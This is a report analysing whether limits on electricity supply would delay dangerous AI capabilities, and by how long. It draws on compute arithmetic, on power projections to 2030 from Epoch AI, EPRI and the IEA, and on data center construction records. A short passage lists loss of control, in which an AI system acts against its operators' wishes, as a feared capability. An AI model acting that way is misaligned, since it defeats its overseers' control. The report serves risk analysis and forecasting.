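# Do energy limits on AI computing delay dangerous capabilities, and by how long?

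## The argument from electricity, and what would count as a meaningful delay

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialized computer chips in data centers. Developers have long made these systems more capable by training them on more chips, and AI's electricity use has grown along with its abilities. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by mid-2026 AI drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Power plants, transmission lines and grid connections take years to build. If developers' demand for electricity grows faster than the supply can, AI progress should slow, and the abilities that worry safety researchers should arrive later.

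The idea is widespread. Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that Goldman Sachs expects energy shortages to stall the AI race. The bank is concerned about the money that investors have put into data centers. Looking further ahead, Horton (2026), a former official in the British government's energy department, argues in *AI is going to run out of power* that the growth of American AI models could slow "without anyone deciding it should" unless companies invest much more in energy infrastructure now. For people who fear what more capable AI might do, that would be a welcome delay that no government had to negotiate, though its value would depend on how long it lasted.

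### From electricity to capability

Power is the rate of electricity use. For large data centers it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), and 1 GW is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 GW for a whole year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world has about 120 GW of data center capacity of all kinds, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) count reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Running at full capacity for a year, those data centers would use about 1,050 TWh. Data centers actually used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the same IEA report, as cited in Centrum.cz's *93 obřích datacenter umělé inteligence může potřebovat výkon celé Velké Británie*, a Czech news article. The comparison is rough because the capacity count is more recent, but it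 shows why power and energy need to be distinguished. A grid must be able to meet the year's highest demand when it occurs, even if total use over the year is modest. This is why *Why American data centers can’t plug in*, a Works in Progress magazine article, claims that the United States has no energy shortage even though electricity is the main obstacle to new data centers. The problem is connecting so many new sites and power plants to the grid.

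Inside the data center, less than half of the power reaches the AI chips, and cooling takes a good part of the rest. The chips turn their share into arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the amount of such work available to AI developers, or used by them, is compute. Four quantities set how fast a site can produce it:

FLOP per second = site power × share of power that reaches the chips × FLOP per unit of energy × utilization

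FLOP per unit of energy is the chips' hardware efficiency. Utilization is the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. It falls when chips have to wait for data from memory or other chips, using electricity without computing, as Maryam Cope explains in *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

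Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), say a data center of somewhat over 1 GW holds about a million chips. They give an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and assume 30% utilization. A million such chips would perform 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. Ostrovsky says recent leading models took around 10^26 FLOP to train, so the million chips could train one in about four days.

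The final training run that produces a model uses only part of a developer's power. Experiments, abandoned attempts and unreleased models use much more. At each of the three developers for which Epoch AI has made estimates (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute, which includes all experiments and training. Compute not used for R&D goes to inference, which is running finished models for users. One reply from a free chatbot takes about 100 trillion FLOP and 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use substantially more.

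Training and inference also differ in where they need power. Developers have mostly trained their largest models inside single data centers, on physically linked chips, so training needs a lot of electricity in a few places. Inference works well from many smaller sites near users. For this reason, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report by the developer of Claude, treats the two as separate problems for the grid.

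### Four dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is one that would let an AI system, or a person using it, cause severe and widespread harm. Developers and their critics worry mostly about four such capabilities.

Developers have specified help with biological weapons more concretely than any other dangerous capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with only basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction. A tester can then ask novices to simulate the central steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

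The second example is large-scale cyberattack, and the third is loss of control, in which a system acts on its own against its operators' wishes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), names both alongside biological weapons. The last example, the automation of AI research, does no direct harm, but AI systems that design their successors could bring all the other dangers forward, possibly faster than people could check the results. There are early signs of this automation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

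Some of these abilities already exist in part, so the argument from electricity applies only to what AI systems cannot yet do.

### The argument in four premises

Few people set the argument out in full. Stated completely, it has four premises:

1. Further dangerous capabilities need much more compute than developers use today.
2. More compute needs more power.
3. Companies and utilities cannot add power at that pace.
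4. Better chips and better algorithms cannot make up the shortfall.

If all four premises hold, dangerous capabilities will come later than they would with unlimited power. But each premise leaves a quantity unspecified ("much more", "that pace", "the shortfall"), so the argument can be sound even if the delay is only a few weeks.

Two kinds of evidence bear on whether further capabilities need much more compute: the record of how performance has risen with compute, and tests of what models trained on known amounts of compute can do. The record supports the premise that they do. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that capabilities grow predictably with the compute and energy that go into training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, similarly describes a developer building a large computer, training a model on it to predict text, and then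 drawing out whatever abilities have emerged. Pachocki tracks progress by the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities, which nobody can yet name, at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Recent models complicate this picture because loss describes only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks such as writing code, and its abilities can improve greatly while its loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's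 in-house version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Capability still depends on compute, which both reinforcement learning and the experiments behind new methods use. But these results weaken the simple version of the premise, in which each new dangerous capability requires a much larger training run.

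At any given level of hardware efficiency, more compute needs more power. This is close to a law of physics, and measurements of chips and data centers confirm it. AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but the power needed to train leading models has doubled annually because demand for compute has so far grown faster than efficiency.

The claim that nobody can add power fast enough draws on engineering projections, construction records and studies of what faster methods cost. It is the most disputed of the four, and it depends on whether power is the binding limit, meaning the input whose shortage sets the pace at a given time, so that more of any other input would not help. A practical test is whether companies have chips they cannot switch on, which indicates that power is the binding limit, or unused grid connections, which indicates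 that chips are. The binding limit can change from year to year and differ between countries.

Whether better chips and algorithms can fill the gap depends partly on trends in efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Multiplying compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date gives effective compute, which capability should follow more closely than the raw count of FLOP. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so Edelman and Ho expect slower growth in compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments and fewer discoveries. A power shortage would then slow algorithmic progress too. Pachocki, however, has watched OpenAI's models suddenly start resolving open problems in mathematics, and thinks a comparable surge of advances in training methods is conceivable as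 soon as 2027. If AI systems can find such advances with little experimenting, a fixed supply of electricity would yield far more capability than past trends suggest.

### What a limit could delay

In this argument, delay means how much later a capability arrives than it would have if power were unlimited and everything else stayed the same. Even with unlimited power, developers would still have to buy chips and raise money, so some of the slowdown would happen anyway. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much later AI systems will master longer tasks if OpenAI's compute grows only as fast as the company projects. That delay has several causes, and electricity accounts for only the part that more power would remove.

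Simple arithmetic shows what the size of a delay depends on. Suppose a capability needs K times today's compute. Compute would grow by a factor g each year with unlimited power, and grows by a smaller factor h with limited power. Then, in years,

delay = (ln K ÷ ln h) − (ln K ÷ ln g)

If the trend of recent years stands in for unlimited power, power doubles annually and hardware efficiency rises by 40%, so compute grows by a factor of g = 2.8 a year. If power could grow by only 50% a year, the factor would be h = 2.1. A capability that needs ten times today's compute would then take 3.1 years instead of 2.2, a delay of about ten months. One that needs only twice today's compute would come three months late. Better algorithms, which these figures leave out, would shorten both paths, but even without them the same shortage delays a distant capability much longer than a close one.

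Slower growth of this sort differs from a fixed ceiling, but writers on the subject often confuse the two. Cope warns of a ceiling and cites ASML, the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which told investors that energy use could cap the training of AI. Yet under Cope's own rule of thumb, "Watt's Law", capability depends on available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, so it can keep growing as long as either factor does. If the supply of power froze and operators kept replacing old chips with new ones, hardware gains of 40% a year would still double compute about every two years. The tenfold increase would take nearly seven years, a long delay of more than four and a half years, but the capability would still come.

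How much a delay matters also depends on what is delayed. A limit on electricity could delay a capability's first appearance at one developer, its spread to other developers, or growth in the number of copies of a capable system that can run at once.

The first appearance of a dangerous capability is probably the hardest to delay, since it takes only one company with enough R&D compute. A company short of power can shift compute from its customers to its researchers. Edelman and Ho note that their expected slowdown applies most directly to a developer's total compute, and that training runs could keep growing at the old pace for a year or two by taking a larger share of it.

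Energy limits affect the spread of capabilities differently, because followers can learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), a newsletter article, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy American models and methods. An American power shortage that slowed the leaders would therefore slow the followers too, even those in a country with electricity to spare.

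The number of copies depends on inference, which a power shortage limits most directly. Even so, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The number of copies matters more for some dangers than for others. A power limit constrains automated AI research, which needs many copies and compute for their experiments, more than it constrains a would-be poisoner, who needs only one conversation.

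### How long is long enough

People who want AI to slow down disagree widely about how much time would help. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches human values and intent). He called the delay "substantial", according to WPXI, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

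Amodei and Lifland use different standards. Six weeks is a lot for a company to give up in a close race, but very little for a research field that does not yet know how to make a superintelligent system safe. A delay of some months from a lack of electricity would be meaningful by Amodei's standard and far too short by Lifland's. Anthropic has also said it will extend its pause if safety work has not progressed enough by January, while a delay caused by a late power plant would end when the plant was ready, regardless of progress on safety.

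### Three positions

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. It offers the kind of evidence the definition requires. CSIS reports that the largest data center companies cannot get enough power for the chips they already own, and that developers choose sites by how soon they can get electricity and care much less about its price. But the paper is about American leadership. A limit on computing in the United States delays dangerous capabilities only if the other premises also hold, and CSIS does not argue for those.

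Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) takes the opposite view. It accepts that getting power is difficult, but argues that this is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because electricity costs so little compared with chips that companies will pay extra to get it sooner. It expects power problems to delay construction by months and doubts that they will add years. This forecast is about construction, and a site that opens months late need not delay a capability by as long, or at all, if its owner can do the work elsewhere.

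Edelman and Ho expect compute to grow more slowly whether or not power is the main constraint. Larger chip factories, data centers and power plants take longer to plan and build, and investors wait to see returns before they commit to the next step. Edelman and Ho are also two of the four authors who play down the power problem. These views are consistent because compute growth can slow for reasons other than electricity, in which case more power plants would do little to make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

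## Projections of AI power demand and supply to 2030 and beyond

Published estimates of how much power AI developers will want, and how much they will get, appear to differ widely. The International Energy Agency expects AI's electricity use to triple between 2025 and 2030, while a trend of doubling every year would multiply it by 32. Converting the figures to the same units removes much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

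### From compute growth to power growth

The most detailed public projection of training power is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, and it wrote the paper with Epoch AI. The calculation starts from the growth of compute and then allows for better hardware efficiency and for longer training runs, which spread the work over more days and so need less power at any moment. In yearly growth factors:

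growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018. EPRI's worked example assumes fourfold growth, with chips becoming 40% more efficient and runs 26% longer each year. Power should therefore grow by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.27 a year. EPRI also estimated the power of leading training runs directly, using hardware details disclosed by developers, and found that it grew 2.2 times a year, close to the calculated rate.

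For the years to 2030, EPRI changed two inputs. It expects training runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because many already last about 100 days and runs longer than 14 or 15 months would be pointless. A rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. EPRI puts efficiency gains at 33–52% a year. The higher figure allows for a switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers less precisely and can roughly double what a chip does with the same energy. If compute keeps growing about 4.2-fold a year, the power of the largest run grows by a factor of 2.2–2.9 a year. It would rise from around 0.1 GW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. At the top of that range, training a single model would take more than 1% of American generating capacity.

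The weakness of this method is that its inputs affect one another. If training runs stop getting longer, a developer might buy more chips to keep compute on trend, or might accept slower growth. A leap in efficiency could lead developers to use more compute, saving no power. EPRI acknowledges both problems. It did not model whether anyone could supply the electricity, so its range estimates how much power developers would want if past trends held.

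EPRI expects the total power capacity of American AI to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030. It based this figure on several estimates, all of which assume that the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity. Extending the growth of installed chips gives 60 GW, and a very fast expansion of chip production gives 70 GW. If the largest technology companies keep raising their spending by 40% a year, the result is 50 GW. If spending grows by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, the result is still 30 GW, six times the 2025 capacity, because the 2025 budgets were already large enough to add about 10 GW worldwide every year.

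### The first full estimate of what power would allow

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, was the first full estimate of how far training could grow before something stopped it. The researchers examined four possible limits and worked out the largest training run that each would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
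| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays similar to those of 2024 hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and a token is a word or part of a word. Latency limits training because its steps must happen in order, and each step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work.

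The researchers concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected that power would likely be the first constraint, followed by chips.

Although the study concludes that power is the first limit AI scaling will reach, its arithmetic suggests that electricity will not hold AI back soon. Its estimate of demand starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 chips drawing 27 MW in all. A training run on trend in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. The study expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 GW.

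American data centers had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would take them to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The researchers guessed that the largest company would hold a third of this and could devote 80% of its share, about 8 GW, to one training run.

On these central figures, supply exceeds demand by a third, and electricity causes no delay before 2030. In the study's pessimistic case, a developer could gather only 2 GW across its linked sites, and its largest run would be about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what the trend projects. At fourfold annual growth, that would put the developer roughly 20 months behind the trend.

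### How the 2024 assumptions have fared

Hardware efficiency has improved faster than the 28% a year the 2024 study assumed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured 34% a year for the leading systems, including their cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI now estimates about 40% for AI hardware. Over six years, annual gains of 40% instead of 28% would cut the power needed for a given training run by about two-fifths. The study's other two efficiency assumptions look sound. DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8-bit arithmetic by 2025, and EPRI expects runs of about 200 days in 2030, close to the length the study used.

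The assumption about AI's total power was much too low. The study assumed about 30 GW of American AI capacity by 2030, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole world had already reached about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The American share is uncertain. EPRI assumes half, while the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset. Those shares would put American capacity at 15 to 22 GW at the end of 2025, at least half of the 2030 figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, since Epoch AI counts the power needed by all chips sold, including any not yet switched on.

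The largest training runs have fallen behind the fourfold-a-year trend that began with GPT-4. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was still on it, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By mid-2026 the trend would have produced runs of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but Ostrovsky puts recent leading models at around 10^26. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, training compute would now have to grow more than fivefold a year. Since total capacity has grown so quickly, developers must be using more of it for experiments and for serving users. A limit on a developer's total power therefore matters more than it seemed to in 2024, and a limit on the power available to one run matters less.

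### Larger machines and a national estimate

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and found that the power needs of the leading ten had doubled roughly every 13 months. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW. If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

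Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but that electricity would probably become the main constraint, because no existing industrial site uses anything close to 9 GW. Their 9 GW projection falls in the middle of EPRI's range, but this is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI's staff worked on both projects and both extrapolate from much the same historical data. The Pilz dataset also covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

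Developers can get around the power limit at a single site by linking several sites. According to Ostrovsky, the largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, but companies could connect data centers by fiber-optic cable if a training run needed 10 GW. Google has already trained models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run over a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

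In July 2025, Anthropic gave a higher estimate, that the United States would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028, two years earlier than in EPRI's projection. The company expected one training run to use 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028, when training alone would need 20 to 25 GW if a handful of companies kept pace with one another. To support its total, it cited outside estimates for 2028: 56 GW for American AI, excluding cooling, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and 117 GW worldwide from the RAND Corporation.

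Anthropic was arguing for faster permits, and its 50 GW is what it thought the country needed to stay in the lead, not a forecast of supply. It said that the United States was not on track and that infrastructure might start to limit American AI significantly by 2028. Still, the total no longer looks extreme. American capacity was 15 to 22 GW at the end of 2025 and would have to grow by 30 to 50% a year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028, which is well below its recent growth rate. The prediction about single runs looks less accurate, given how little compute recent models have used.

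### Why the International Energy Agency expects slower growth

The IEA's April 2026 outlook projects that the world's data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. It projects that consumption by AI-focused data centers will triple over the same period, which is growth of about 25% a year.

Epoch AI's yearly doubling, however, mainly describes the leading training runs and the largest sites. For all AI data centers together, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects energy demand growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Leading training runs can grow faster than the total for a while because one such run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity in 2025 and can take a growing share. The IEA's satellite tracking also shows yearly doubling at the largest sites, with the capacity of "AI factories", the most advanced data centers built for AI, more than tripling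 in 18 months.

The two organizations also measure different things. Epoch AI's 30 GW is a capacity, meaning the power AI data centers would draw if all their chips ran at full load at once. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's maximum rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The IEA projects consumption, which is lower because data centers seldom run at full load. Dominion, the largest utility in northern Virginia, says the data centers it serves use about 60% of their capacity on average, and EPRI assumes 70% for AI.

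The IEA's figures and the projection by EPRI and Epoch AI imply similar average power demand from AI in 2030. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, projects that conventional data centers will use 40% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. Combined with the IEA's totals, this implies that AI-focused data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030, an average of 58 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI projected just over 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2030, which would draw 60 to 70 GW on average at a load of 60 to 70%.

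EPRI forecasts rapid growth and the IEA much slower growth, but both reach nearly the same level. Their growth rates differ mostly because EPRI started from about 7 GW of average use and the IEA from about 19 GW. The IEA's starting figure is probably higher because the IEA counts everything in a data center built for AI and because EPRI relied on older data.

The most recent extrapolation is still higher than the IEA's projection. Ostrovsky writes that American AI alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Depending on the American share of the total, that suggests 130 to 200 GW worldwide, or average use of 80 to 140 GW, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times the IEA's figure.

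#### Shipments, projects and trends

Some of the remaining difference between forecasts comes from the evidence analysts start with. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares the main forecasts for the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, counts shipments of computing equipment and estimates how hard the machines will work. EPRI's latest scenarios count data centers that are operating, under construction or planned, and vary the share that developers finish. The IEA also starts with equipment, but puts it into a model of the whole energy system. The following figures cover all American data centers in 2030, because these forecasts do not separate AI in the same way. They come from LBNL's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), EPRI's 2026 update of *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, and the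 IEA's 2025 edition as Mytton cites it.

| Forecast | Starting point | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, cited by Mytton | Equipment and an energy-system model | 426 | 49 GW |
| Blanford and colleagues | Projects built, under way and planned | 380 to 790 | 43 to 90 GW |
| LBNL | Equipment shipments | 649 (range 521 to 843) | 74 GW (59 to 96) |

LBNL's central estimate is about 50% higher than the IEA's, even though both count equipment. LBNL's estimate depends heavily on assumptions about use. It rose from 649 to 782 TWh when LBNL raised the assumed idle power and utilization of AI servers, but only to 664 TWh when it added more specialized chips. A project list has a different weakness, because developers can announce sites they never build. Blanford and colleagues warn against reading announced capacity as a forecast of near-term peak demand. Mytton considers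 the list useful to grid planners because it shows where developers want the grid to expand, but noisy as a prediction.

#### Forecasts with the bottlenecks already in them

The IEA's outlook also differs from EPRI's training projection in allowing for shortages. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the IEA's 2025 report, projected 945 TWh for 2030. A year later the agency changed the figure by only 5 TWh, although five technology companies had spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. The agency says this is because bottlenecks now make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the press release for the new report, lists bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, and advanced chips and other computer components.

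This is the best sign in any of the projections that physical limits are slowing AI's growth. It does not show how much of the slowing comes from electricity, because the IEA groups power equipment with chips and says investor sentiment could also change the pace. The gap between the IEA's projection and an unconstrained trend cannot be treated as a measure of power shortage.

The IEA's outlook, in which electricity use at AI-focused data centers triples between 2025 and 2030, also implies a sharp slowdown in growth. Use grew by 50% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate for two more years, growth would have to fall to 10% a year from 2028 to 2030 to match the outlook. Data for 2026 and 2027 should therefore show fairly soon whether the IEA's projection is too low.

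If the IEA's outlook is right, electricity use would grow 1.25 times a year. With hardware efficiency improving by 40% a year, compute would then grow 1.75 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take 4.1 years. With Epoch AI's figure of 1.6 times for electricity growth, the same increase would take 2.9 years. The difference of a little over a year combines the effects of every bottleneck in the IEA's outlook, so electricity limits alone would account for a shorter delay.

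### When yearly doubling must end

AI power demand cannot keep doubling every year far into the 2030s. The IEA's 950 TWh is about 3% of the electricity it expects the world to use in 2030, which implies a total of roughly 32,000 TWh, or an average of 3,600 GW. The present world average is about 3,500 GW. If AI power demand doubled annually from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would reach 240 GW at the end of 2028, 960 GW at the end of 2030 and 3,840 GW at the end of 2032. It would pass the present world average after 6.9 years, or only about nine months later if data centers ran at 60% of capacity.

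AI capacity would exceed total power generation sooner in the United States. American power plants produced 477 GW on average in 2023, and the country's 15 to 22 GW of AI capacity would exceed that during 2030 if it doubled every year. Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for the end of the decade therefore implies much slower growth in American AI capacity, although it is presented as a continuation of the trend.

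Yearly doubling would become hard to sustain well before AI needed all the world's electricity. Global demand grew by 3% in 2025, or about 105 GW of average use. If AI capacity doubled every year, it would grow by 60 GW in 2027, 120 GW in 2028 and 240 GW in 2029. By 2028 or 2029, AI would need more new electricity each year than the whole world added in 2025. Power companies can build faster than they do now, and Anthropic notes that China connected more than 400 GW of new capacity in a single year, against several dozen gigawatts in the United States. But faster building would only delay the point at which doubling stops, because each doubling requires as much new power as AI already uses.

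| Growth in total AI power | Years until it equals world output |
|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 7 |
| 1.6 times a year (Epoch AI's projection for all AI) | 10 |
| 1.25 times a year (the IEA's tripling by 2030) | 21 |

EPRI reaches a similar conclusion for training. The power and hardware cost of the largest runs both roughly double each year, which would multiply them a thousandfold in a decade. EPRI therefore expects fourfold growth in training compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s", unless AI transforms the economy first. Chip costs may well end the trend before electricity limits do.

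The largest training runs could keep growing after total AI power stops doubling. If a run's power grows 2.1 times a year and the total grows 1.6 times, the run's share rises from 2.5% to 25% in about eight and a half years. According to the 2024 study, 25% is roughly the share one company could devote to a single run. A company that wanted a very large model could therefore keep expanding its training into the early 2030s even as electricity for AI became scarce, but it would have less power for its experiments and customers.

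The IEA expects more room for growth after 2030 than before, because manufacturers are investing now to relieve the shortages of energy equipment and chips. The agency is comparing the 2030s with a path on which AI's electricity use only triples by 2030, to about 1.6% of the world's total. From that level, it could double several more times before the size of the world's power supply became the obstacle.

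## What construction records show

Large data centers are hard to hide, so outsiders can check how fast companies are adding power. Epoch AI has found that the largest sites keep doubling in size in less than a year, while other trackers expected up to half of the capacity due in 2026 to arrive late. Both can be right because developers announce far more capacity than they build.

### How outsiders measure a data center

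Epoch AI relies mainly on satellite images. AI chips turn their electricity into heat, so a large site needs rows of chillers and cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how it measures this equipment to infer how much power the site can use. When a company discloses the number and type of its chips, Epoch AI uses a more reliable method, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about four in five of its estimates of IT power, the power for computing hardware alone, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

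Dates are uncertain too. High-resolution satellite images are sporadic, and clouds can obscure the lower-resolution ones that arrive about every three days. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling and power equipment is still missing. Building and air-quality permits help, but requirements vary between local authorities, and each filing describes a project at only one point in time. Company statements are inconsistent because "operational" can mean either that a site has power or that its chips are running. Latitude Media, an energy news site, reports that Amazon, Meta and the partners in OpenAI's Stargate project do not share their construction timelines.

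None of these methods shows whether a company has chips it cannot switch on, which would be the clearest sign that power is the binding limit. Comparing the chips sold with the capacity in operation could show this in principle, but Epoch AI has not located enough of that capacity. By the end of March 2026, it had found 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, about a quarter of the 20.2 million sold through 2025. Epoch AI's research index *AI data centers* reports that its coverage had risen to 44% of the world's AI compute by September. Epoch AI's total of about 30 GW for the end of 2025 cannot identify idle chips either, because it counts every chip sold, whether or not it is running.

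### How fast the largest sites have grown

In August 2024 the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI had the computing capacity of 80,000 H100 chips. By late May 2026 the largest had the capacity of 760,000. Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten successive records and found that capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten data points, each of which is uncertain too. When the researchers randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth factors fell between 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

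The record for power has grown more slowly than the record for computation. It has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a 2.3-fold increase each year. The difference between the two rates implies that chips deliver about 43% more computation per unit of power each year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI estimates for AI hardware in general. The IEA reports that the capacity of AI factories more than tripled in 18 months, which is similar to the growth in the power record.

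Companies are quickly building AI data centers that each use as much electricity as a large city. In November 2025 Epoch AI found, partly from companies' own projections, that the sites it tracked take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW, including cooling. xAI (now SpaceXAI) expected the fastest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to reach 1 GW in 12 months, but it probably took 13 to 17.

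Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW, and its later estimates provide a check on those forecasts. The last column below converts IT power to total power using Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling (20 to 40%), on the assumption that each site's computing capacity per megawatt stayed constant.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | What later estimates imply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | About March 2026 |
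| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and August 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | Still 0.8 to 0.9 GW in November |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Still 0.8 to 0.9 GW in November |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Between May and November 2026 |

The leading developers' sites therefore run late, typically by a few months. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the two sites still below 1 GW are at least six and eight months late, but an error of 15 to 25% in those estimates would put both above 1 GW.

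Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected the size that six of the largest sites would reach by mid-November. In its latest database, Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta have reached their projected sizes or come within a fraction of a percent. Prometheus has 770,000 H100-equivalents instead of the projected 1 million. The developer QTS was due to open a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with almost 1 million, but that site is not yet among the five largest.

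### How much of the 2026 pipeline is late

The most widely quoted estimate of delay comes from the research firm Sightline Climate, which concluded that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 was unlikely to open on time. In February 2026 the firm was tracking 777 data centers of more than 50 MW announced since January 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. According to its own summary in the energy trade publication Utility Dive (2026), developers planned to open at least 16 GW of this during 2026, in about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

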